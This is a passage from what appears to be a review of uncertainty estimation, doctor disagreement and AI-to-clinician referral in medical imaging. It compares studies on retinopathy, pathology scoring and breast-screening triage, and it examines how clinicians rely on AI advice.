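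Wrong labels probably don't explain much of this. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the shared errors, and a pathologist had examined the tissue in 245 of them. These cases were therefore hard to judge from a photograph, but a biopsy could still settle the diagnosis. Poor photographs explain a little more. The dermatologists judged 18 of the 270 photographs too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose, and such photographs were more common among the shared errors.

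Cino and colleagues selected photographs that the networks had misclassified, so their result doesn't show that flagging uncertain predictions would have found them. If the networks agreed on a wrong diagnosis, an ensemble's variance would have been low.

### Uncertainty and disagreement between pathologists

*Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (Xu, Azam and colleagues, 2026) directly compared uncertainty with doctors' disagreement. The system estimates the percentage of lung tumour cells that carry the protein PD-L1, which helps oncologists decide whether to offer immunotherapy. Fifteen networks each produce an estimate, and the standard deviation of their estimates is the uncertainty. Three pathologists also scored every slide independently.

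On 114 slides that the networks had not been trained on, the uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the size of the system's error and 0.71 with the spread of the pathologists' scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the slides in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Removing the 17 most uncertain slides lowered the system's average error from 6.7 to 5.0 percentage points and the average difference between two pathologists from 6.4 to 4.9.

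This is good evidence that the slides with high uncertainty were also the ones pathologists disagreed on, but the scoring scale may explain part of the overlap. As with retinopathy grades, scores near the bottom of the scale have little room to vary, so networks will tend to agree with one another on the many slides with scores near zero, and so will pathologists. Only 16 of the 114 slides had a reference score of 50% or more, but 12 of those were among the 17 slides with the highest uncertainty.

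Referring slides based on uncertainty also didn't reduce disagreement at the 1% cut-off, one of the two thresholds that guide treatment. The system's estimate and the pathologists' average fell on different sides of the cut-off for 19.9% of slides before referral and 23.0% of the slides left after it.

Similar overall rates of disagreement can hide differences between doctors and AI models. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of chest X-rays with 2 to 36 readers per image, doctors disagreed with each other 31.8% of the time and three AI models disagreed with each other 33.8% of the time, but the rates for individual findings differed substantially.

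#### Everyday images

The match between network uncertainty and human disagreement is weaker outside medicine. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight networks on each of two image collections in which several people had labelled every test image. The rank correlation between one network's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 for small photographs of objects and animals, and 0.41 to 0.55 for facial expressions. On 50% of the object photographs and 34% of the faces, all eight networks chose the same label even though people disagreed.

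The 50% figure is less serious than it sounds, because each object photograph had about 51 human labels and a single dissenting label counts as disagreement. If each person mislabeled just 1% of the photographs, about 40% of the photographs would have at least one dissenting label. Most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 object photographs in this group, so their low uncertainty was a good sign that they were right, even though it was a poor guide to whether people agreed.

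#### How careful labelling hides disagreement

Singh and Pakrashi blame the usual practice of training on one label per image. Suppose 60% of ophthalmologists would give a certain kind of photograph grade 2 and the rest grade 1. The standard training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the recorded labels:

| Recorded label | Best prediction for grade 2 | Variance |
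|---|---|---|
| One ophthalmologist's grade | 60% | 0.24 |
| Majority of 11 | 75% | 0.19 |
| Majority of 101 | 98% | 0.02 |

Training on better labels makes the network confident about photographs on which doctors still disagree. For variance to follow that disagreement, a hospital would have to train the network on the doctors' individual grades. Even that wouldn't be enough with a Gaussian process layer, because contradictory grades affect its variance only through its fitted settings.

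### Predicting disagreement directly

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* that a clinic looking for cases doctors would disagree on shouldn't use a classifier's variance. They instead train a network to predict the disagreement directly. Its training target is either the variance of the doctors' grades or the chance that two of the recorded grades, chosen at random, differ.

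Doctors often know things about a patient that the image doesn't show. Suppose two patients have identical retinal photographs but different medical histories. Every doctor gives the first patient grade 0 and the second grade 2, so the doctors don't disagree about either patient.

A classifier that gets only the photograph learns to put half its probability on each grade, which gives a variance of 1. A network trained on disagreement gets a target of 0 for both patients and correctly predicts 0. In general,

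classifier's variance = average disagreement about a patient + variance of the average grade between patients who look alike

The last term is how much the classifier overestimates disagreement. Raghu and colleagues prove that a broad family of measures, including entropy, produces a similar overestimate.

The extra term is useful, though, to a clinic that wants to find the network's errors. The network has a 50% chance of misgrading each patient, while a doctor who has the history would grade both correctly. The term measures the difficulty that affects the network but not the doctor. The proof supports direct prediction for finding patients who need a second opinion, but not for finding wrong predictions.

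Hidden information only partly explains why direct prediction works. Raghu and colleagues blurred everyday images and assigned noisier labels to the blurrier ones, without hiding anything from the network. Direct prediction still identified images with conflicting labels better, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.76 on one collection and 0.85 against 0.79 on another.

#### Results on retinal photographs

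Their main dataset had one to three doctors' grades for most photographs, and more than 20% of the photographs had grades on both sides of the threshold for referable disease. A smaller test set usually had more than ten grades per photograph, mostly from specialists, plus a consensus grade that three doctors reached by discussion. The table gives the AUC for identifying each kind of disagreement, with ranges where Raghu and colleagues tested several versions:

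| Disagreement to identify | Spread of classifier's probabilities | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High variance between doctors' grades | 0.706 | 0.729–0.748 |
| Different grades from different doctors | 0.734–0.766 | 0.781 |
| Majority grade differs from consensus | 0.779–0.790 | 0.798–0.810 |
| Majority and consensus differ on referable disease | 0.842–0.855 | 0.859–0.862 |

The first two rows compare versions trained for the task in question. Direct prediction does slightly better in every comparison, but on referable disease the best versions differ by less than 0.01. Raghu and colleagues also ranked photographs by how far individual grades lay from the consensus. On average, direct prediction ranked them about as well as five doctors' grades would, and the classifier ranked them about as well as four would.

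A classifier's output predicted doctors' disagreement well above chance, which can also be read as support for ordinary variance. But this classifier was trained on the full distribution of grades for each photograph that had more than one.

### When the recorded label is one opinion of several

When graders disagree, an apparent error may be a defensible reading. This can make variance look like a better warning than it is.

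Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs are contested. On these, the network gives the grade that 65% of ophthalmologists would give, and the recorded label is one ophthalmologist's grade, so 70 of the 200 count as errors. The other 800 are clear to any ophthalmologist, but the network misgrades 20 of them because they come from an unfamiliar camera. The variance is high on every contested photograph and low on every clear one:

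| Photographs | Variance | Counted as right | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | High | 130 | 70 |
| Clear | Low | 780 | 20 |

The flag catches 70 of 90 errors, and the error-detection AUROC is 0.82 if ties count as half. Most ophthalmologists would have agreed with the network on all 70, however, and any ophthalmologist would have corrected the 20 that the flag misses. The variance is rightly high on photographs that ophthalmologists disagree about, but the test is flawed because it counts a difference of opinion the same as a plain mistake.

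Sometimes the label is wrong. In the PD-L1 study, one pathologist corrected three scores after a check of slides on which readers differed widely. Two of those three slides had the highest uncertainty in the collection.

#### Scoring against a divided panel

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the experts' individual votes in the evaluation. If six of ten experts see a disease on an X-ray, the X-ray counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one. A majority vote would treat it the same as an X-ray on which all ten see the disease.

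Lionetti and colleagues scored four networks on nine diagnostic tasks involving skin lesions and chest X-rays, using both the ordinary AUC and a vote-weighted AUC. The R² between the two scores (1 means that one determines the other exactly) ranged from 0.982 for scarring of the lung to 0.465 for collapsed lung. Each R² comes from only four networks, so the exact values mean little, but on several tasks a different network came first under the weighted score. In a separate benchmark for finding mislabelled images, weighting moved one method from second place to near the bottom. Rankings were also more stable under the weighted scores when they resampled the annotations.

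They applied this to diagnoses, not to uncertainty scores. One could extend it by counting a grade that 65% of doctors share as 0.35 of an error. In the example of 1,000 photographs, however, the contested photographs would still contribute 70 errors, and the AUROC would still be 0.82. Only separate results for clear and contested photographs would reveal the problem, because the AUROC among the clear ones is 0.5.

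*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) also groups cases by how much doctors agreed, but it measures accuracy instead of uncertainty. For an enlarged heart, when agreement among doctors was 60%, Google's Gemini 3.0 Preview matched the reference label on 63% of cases and doctors matched it on 66%. When agreement was 80%, the model scored 72% and doctors 79%. A low score on contested cases may therefore be weak evidence about the model.

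### Early disease

Mild disease is easy to mistake for health, and a patient whose disease is missed may not get early treatment that can prevent later damage. *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI* proposes that a doctor check all the positive results and the most uncertain negative ones. If that doctor disagrees with the model, a second doctor decides.

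The paper compares two ways of choosing the uncertain negatives: how close the ensemble's average probability is to the threshold, and how much the networks' probabilities vary. It concludes from a proof and from retinopathy experiments that the average is the better guide. The proof assumes that the probabilities for each photograph follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, whose two parameters α and β always have the same sum. With an average probability m, this gives

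variance between networks = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1)

The variance then depends only on the average, so it adds no information and is harder to estimate. With five networks, α + β = 8, and two photographs whose true averages are 20% and 40%, the difference between the averages is about twice its typical sampling error. The difference between the variances is only 0.4 times its typical sampling error, so ranking by variance would often put the photographs in the wrong order.

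The argument depends heavily on the assumption, which excludes photographs with the same average but different amounts of disagreement. Those are the photographs on which variance could help. The retinopathy experiments are therefore better evidence that the average outperforms variance in practice. The paper also suggests that early disease may be a harder problem for uncertainty scores than images from outside the training data.

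Early disease is hard for doctors too. Raghu and colleagues cite evidence that individual doctors tend to give lower retinopathy grades than a consensus does. Some photographs that most individual doctors graded as healthy received a different consensus grade. The spread of the classifier's probabilities distinguished these from the ones the consensus also graded as healthy with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81, and direct prediction reached 0.83 to 0.85. A single doctor checking such a photograph may well miss the same early signs as the others, so it could be worth having several doctors discuss it.

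### Whether data and model uncertainty can be separated

In principle, a clinic could choose between a panel and a single doctor by looking at data uncertainty and model uncertainty separately. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) recommends asking a human about an unfamiliar but clear image, and taking a new picture if the object isn't visible. Both uses work only if each estimate rises with its own source of uncertainty and doesn't change when only the other source does.

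Methods for separating model uncertainty from data uncertainty were tested on everyday images, a table of wine measurements and brain recordings. Training on anything from 1% to 100% of the data should change only model uncertainty, and randomly swapping labels should change mainly data uncertainty. None of the methods passed completely. On a standard set of everyday images, for example, estimated data uncertainty usually rose as the training set grew, although the images were no more ambiguous. Deep ensembles were among the best methods.

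Part of the problem is that the estimate of model uncertainty is the variance between passes. If a photograph is so blurred that every pass gives a 50% probability of disease, that variance is zero, even if the photograph also comes from a camera that the network was never trained on.

#### Evidence from medical images

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of methods to outline lung nodules, throat tumours and parts of the retina. Four or five experts had outlined each image. If the methods successfully separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty, data uncertainty should match the experts' disagreement more closely, and model uncertainty should be better at detecting altered images or images from a different camera.

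Most combinations followed this pattern, and ensembles did so most clearly. But wherever a method estimated model uncertainty separately, model uncertainty averaged less than a fifth of data uncertainty, so total uncertainty was nearly the same as data uncertainty alone. Simple ensembles of ordinary softmax networks did best overall.

Data uncertainty and model uncertainty can also correlate about equally with disagreement between people. In a test on faces, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) found that disagreement between annotators had a rank correlation of 0.66 with data uncertainty and 0.59 with model uncertainty. Faces with high model uncertainty therefore tended to be hard for people too.

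#### How much overlap is natural

Estimates of ambiguity and model uncertainty can overlap without the method having failed, because rare images may also be ambiguous. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reported very strong correlations between the two estimates. It also found correlations of up to 0.45 between measured ambiguity and estimated model uncertainty, and concluded that some overlap is inevitable.

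Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, measured how much model uncertainty and data uncertainty naturally overlap. They generated artificial outcomes for 13 real datasets so that they knew the true uncertainties. True model uncertainty, defined as the spread of plausible answers given the training data, had an average correlation of 0.42 with true data uncertainty. For a version of SNGP, the correlation between the two estimates was only 0.04 higher than the true correlation under this definition, and 0.17 higher under a broader one that includes the model's systematic errors.

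That version of SNGP and another Gaussian process method were the most accurate of the 17 methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested, which is encouraging for distance-based output layers. However, the data were tables of numbers, and a network can discard much less relevant detail from these than from images. Under the broader definition, even SNGP's estimates of model uncertainty had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the true values.

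#### Whether a better image would help

A clinic can't tell from high data uncertainty whether to retake an image, because some ambiguity remains in even the best one. *Finer Disentanglement of Aleatoric Uncertainty Can Accelerate Chemical Histopathology Imaging* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2025) describes an attempt to predict which ambiguity a better image would remove. The researchers started with quick, coarse infrared scans of breast tissue and chose about a fifth of the pixels for a detailed scan.

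| Pixels chosen for the detailed scan | F1 score for tissue type | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.3% |
| Random | 54.5% | 3.8% |
| Highest data uncertainty | 55.8% | 3.5% |
| Data uncertainty that a better scan should resolve | 54.9% | 3.2% |
| All | 60.5% | 2.1% |

The finer distinction improved calibration the most, but simply rescanning the pixels with the highest data uncertainty gave a better F1 score.

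#### A doctor shown two numbers

Model uncertainty is usually much smaller than data uncertainty. If a screen shows a data uncertainty of 0.20 and a model uncertainty of 0.03, the doctor therefore shouldn't infer that the image resembles the network's training data. The doctor needs to compare each value with its own normal range at that clinic. It is also unclear which value better predicts error, because the better one differed between glaucoma and skin lesions in Xu and Fan's tests of CUPID.

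For now, it seems safest to have one doctor look at the image first, whether model uncertainty or data uncertainty is high. The doctor can see whether the image is blurred and may know the patient's history, so is better placed than the network to decide whether to take a new photograph or consult a panel. A clinic that wants to automate this decision could first have several doctors independently read a sample of flagged images. If they disagree about as often when model uncertainty is high as when data uncertainty is high, the type of uncertainty is no reason to send one group to a panel and the other to a single doctor.

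## Whether flagging uncertain cases improves care

Sending a case to a doctor helps the patient only if the doctor reads it more accurately than the model. The clinic also needs time for the extra reading. Most of the evidence on both points comes from breast screening. Many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than ten women in a thousand have cancer, so having AI do even some of the reading could save a lot of work.

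### Letting AI decide the certain cases

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a strategy tested by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands that splits mammograms between an AI system and radiologists. The system computes a probability of malignancy for each examination and an uncertainty for that probability. If the uncertainty is low, the system alone decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

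The data came from 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. They included 332 cancers found by screening and 34 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Verboom and colleagues chose their thresholds on half of the women and tested the strategy on the other half:

| | Two radiologists read everything | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 61.9% |
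| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.6 |

The AI system was more accurate when its uncertainty was low. Its AUC for cancer was 0.96 on the certain examinations and 0.87 on the uncertain ones. The system came from ScreenPoint Medical, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

#### The uncertainty measure

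HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025) reports that Verboom and colleagues tried eight uncertainty measures. They chose the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region of the breast. For a yes/no label, this entropy ranks examinations in the same order as total variance.

Verboom argues that the probability of malignancy is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep networks tend to be overconfident. The chosen uncertainty measure is still calculated from a probability, although that probability may differ from the final score for the whole examination. The result therefore supports referring cases based on uncertainty, but it does not show that the spread between predictions adds anything.

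A plain score also saved radiologists a lot of reading in a simulation. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* used Norwegian examinations that an AI system had scored from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the programme treats examinations scored 1 to 5 as negative, and two radiologists read the rest. This would halve the reading, and screening would find cancer in 0.60% of examinations instead of 0.61%. The two studies used different AI systems in different countries, so they can't show which score is better.

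#### A cancer with low uncertainty

RSNA describes one cancer that the hybrid strategy would have missed. Only the second of two radiologists saw something suspicious in the mammogram of a 52-year-old woman. The programme recalled her after arbitration, and she had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI system gave the examination a malignancy score of 30, too low for a recall, and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain, so no radiologist would have read it under the hybrid strategy.

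The system also scored two invasive cancers too low for a recall, at 40 and 44. Their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98, so the strategy would have sent both to radiologists. If these entropies are in bits, the missed cancer had the lowest mean probability, at about 13%, compared with about 28% and 42% for these two.

RSNA says the strategy would have missed only one screen-detected cancer. That doesn't quite fit the sensitivities in the same press release, 85.4% for the AI system when certain and 88.9% for two radiologists. With roughly 77 cancers among the certain examinations, the difference would be two or three cancers. Either number is small, but the test included few cancers.

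#### What the simulation leaves out

The study was retrospective. The radiologists had made their decisions years earlier, and none of them knew that an AI system would refer only some examinations. Verboom says a prospective trial would be the ideal next step. Verboom also told AJMC (2025), a journal of managed care, that the numbers probably won't carry over to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

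Women might not accept this approach, because the AI system alone would make about 19% of the recall decisions and most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. According to RSNA, Verboom suggested that radiologists could also review the AI system's recalls, which would add little work because recalls are rare.

### Decision referral in German screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a similar division of work on German mammograms. Their network gives each examination a malignancy score between 0 and 1. Scores below a lower threshold count as confidently normal and scores above an upper threshold as confidently suspicious. A radiologist decides the rest, which count as uncertain only because their scores fall between the two thresholds.

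The external test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training images. By moving the thresholds, a programme can choose between saving work and finding more cancers:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly triaged as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
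| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, more automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, more cancers found | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The network alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the combination was better than either. This is possible because the network did better than the radiologists on the examinations where it made confident predictions, with an AUC of 0.982.

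The comparison is with one radiologist, although German screening uses two. The test included only cancers that screening had found, so it couldn't count cancers that both radiologists had missed. The simulation also assumes that radiologists accept every confident AI result, including the wrong ones. Vara, which makes the system, funded the study and employed several of its researchers.

#### The system in use

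In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied radiologists' use of a later version of this system. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used it.

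The system again used a suspiciousness score from 0 to 1 with two thresholds. It tagged low-scoring examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. For the highest scores it had a "safety net": if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious, the viewer showed an alert, marked the suspicious region and asked for a second look. Radiologists still read every examination. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the results were:

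| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Of these, ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Recalls | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI, with a 95% interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but it isn't evidence for flagging uncertain cases, because the radiologists got no message on examinations between the two thresholds. Most of the benefit probably came from the safety net, a warning that the AI system is confident and the radiologist may be wrong. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The total difference in detection between the groups was 1.0 per 1,000.

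The confident normal tags mainly saved time. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with the tag and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. In a calculation that assumes radiologists skip the tagged examinations, reading falls by 56.7% and detection stays 16.7% higher than in the control group.

PRAIM wasn't randomised, and some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations with a normal tag but switched to their old software for the others, which made cancer rarer in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting, and the result held in a range of further checks. It is too early to know how many interval cancers the AI group will have. Some of the additional cases of carcinoma in situ might never have become invasive, so finding them may not have helped those women.

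### Referring only where the doctor does better

Unlike a threshold on uncertainty, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) takes into account how well doctors do on the cases it refers to them. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023.

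CoDoC takes the confidence score of an existing diagnostic system and doesn't need access to the image or the network. It learns from past cases where the score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis are all known. It uses these to estimate how often doctors are right at each score, and smooths the estimates because there may be few cases of disease.

Suppose the score is high enough for the AI system to call a patient diseased. Deferring to a doctor helps if the patient is healthy and the doctor says so, and does harm if the patient is diseased and the doctor misses it. CoDoC maximises a weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity, with weights λ and 1 − λ, which means that it should defer when

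(1 − λ) · h > λ · m

Among all healthy patients, h is the share who have this score and whom the doctor would clear. Among all diseased patients, m is the share who have this score and whom the doctor would miss. Suppose h is 1.8% and m is 1%. If sensitivity and specificity each have a weight of 0.5, CoDoC defers to the doctor, because 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 is more than 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If sensitivity has a weight of 0.7 and specificity 0.3, CoDoC keeps the AI result, because 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 is less than 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

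On mammograms from 25,856 British women, the results were:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, readings per examination fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, though the specificities in the table correspond to a reduction of about 20%.

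The results on tuberculosis show more about the limits of referral. Five commercial systems read chest X-rays from Bangladesh to decide who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC raised the specificity of three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without appreciably lowering sensitivity, but it didn't improve on the two most accurate. To test whether a better referral rule could, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC learn directly from the test cases and defer in up to ten separate ranges of the score. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on those two systems alone. The systems did make errors, but the radiologists weren't sufficiently better at any score to make referral worthwhile. A clinic could run the same check on its own past cases before buying an uncertainty score.

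In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) found that uncertainty can still help a system that learns when to defer. To reach an F1 score of 0.96 in diagnosing fluid around the lung, their method referred 36% of patients, while a version without uncertainty information referred 69%.

CoDoC's results also come from past readings, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical settings hypothetical. The main studies of referral used these scores:

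| Study | Score for deciding who reads | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Verboom and colleagues | Entropy of a mean probability | Simulation on past examinations |
| Leibig and colleagues, mammography | Malignancy score, two thresholds | Simulation on past examinations |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Suspiciousness score, two thresholds | Use in screening, not randomised |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | Confidence score, with learned ranges for deferral | Simulation on past examinations |

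None of them referred cases by the variance of an output layer.

### The cost of catching nearly every failure

Reviewing flagged cases can take a lot of staff time when failures are common and the clinic wants to catch nearly all of them. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers averaged the outputs of three quite different programs and measured uncertainty around the resulting outline. They counted an outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with an expert's. They used 30% of the outlines to set the threshold for a flag and tested it on the rest.

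| Uncertainty measure | Failures caught | Flags that marked a failure | Outlines flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged probability | 91.7% | 44.2% | 35% |
| Variance between the programs | 83% | about 35% | about 26% |

Of 100 outlines, entropy would flag about 35, of which 15 would be failures and 20 false alarms. Variance flagged fewer outlines but missed about twice as large a share of the failures. When failure was defined instead by how far the outline was from the expert's, variance caught 55.6% of failures and entropy caught 88.9%.

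These percentages are averages over three small datasets with 59 patients in all. The comparison between entropy and variance is rough because the percentages don't fit a single set of scans. The entropy figures imply about 17 failures per 100 outlines, while the variance figures imply 11.

Checking 35 in 100 outlines saves a lot of time if an expert would otherwise draw every one by hand, but it adds work if the clinic would otherwise accept them all. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues point out that the time needed to correct a flagged outline also matters, and that a map of the uncertain regions could shorten it.

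### How clinicians respond when AI defers

The simulations assume that a doctor reads a referred case as if no AI system existed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient may have any combination of the three, and each has its own treatment.

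The clinicians worked through nine written cases based on real patients, the first three without AI help. For the other six, one randomly chosen group saw an AI prediction for every cause. The other group saw only some of the predictions, with the rest replaced by a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message could appear whether or not the model had predicted that the patient had the condition.

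The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. They hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. No uncertainty score described so far comes close to that, so the experiment shows how clinicians respond to an almost perfect flag. For the conditions it would select, the results were:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatment given | Needed treatment missed |
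|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken deferral to mean that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other causes. The rate of missed treatment was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool, and only 2 points higher among those who had, but the latter group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

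Missed treatment rose by about the same amount in both AI groups, but the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the rise. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to retinopathy, where there is only one grade to show or withhold. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on wildlife images, in which hiding the whole prediction did reduce the harm from AI errors. For a clinic that refers doubtful photographs, it is safest to assume that the wording of the referral needs testing as well as the score.

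### Showing the uncertainty to the doctor

A clinic could instead show every prediction with its uncertainty. Some doctors would welcome this. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, an interview study, a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, lists certainty signals among the factors that influenced whether clinicians trusted AI to the right degree.

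Direct experiments are scarce. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine pictures of blood cells, each with a predicted cell type and an uncertainty score. The score came from how badly a second network reconstructed the image, with more weight on the parts that mattered for the prediction. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, three with high uncertainty and three with low. The experts agreed with the wrong prediction in 12 of their 30 responses to these six.

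Wang and colleagues conclude that an uncertainty score alone is not enough to prevent overreliance. That seems right, but no one saw the predictions without a score, and the experts might have agreed with even more of them if they had. The 12 responses also combine errors that the score flagged with errors that it didn't. When the experts then saw which parts of the image caused the uncertainty, their confidence in the flagged errors tended to fall. The effect on errors with low uncertainty was mixed, and confidence in the wrong prediction rose in four responses.

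#### Reassurance from a missing flag

Flagging uncertain cases can do harm if doctors become less careful with unflagged ones. Suppose that doctors review all of a model's diagnoses, including 100 wrong ones, and correct 60 of the errors. The clinic then adds a flag that marks half of the errors, and doctors correct 40 of those 50. If they trust the unflagged diagnoses so much that they correct fewer than 20 of the other 50 errors, they correct fewer errors in total than they did without the flag.

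None of these experiments measured both halves of that sum, but some show how strongly wrong AI advice can influence doctors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An unflagged error would look to a doctor much like one of these wrong suggestions.

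PRAIM's normal tag is a real example of such reassurance, and its effect is unclear. Among examinations that the AI system classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). Radiologists recalled slightly more of these women in the AI group than in the control group (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which doesn't fit well with the possibility that seeing the tag made them look less carefully. The counts are small and unadjusted, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI viewer.

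Other recent results are more encouraging. In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' accuracy rose at every level of model confidence, and they made an error by adopting a wrong AI result in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. That percentage is low partly because it includes the many observations on which the AI system was right, so it doesn't measure the risk when the system is wrong.

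Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists were wrong and the AI system was right on 1,384 occasions. The dermatologists switched to the right answer on only 139 of them. On another 569 occasions, the dermatologists were right and the AI system was wrong, and they kept the right answer on 487. Warning these doctors about doubtful predictions could have prevented at most 82 errors, whereas persuading them to accept more of the reliable predictions could have prevented up to 1,245.
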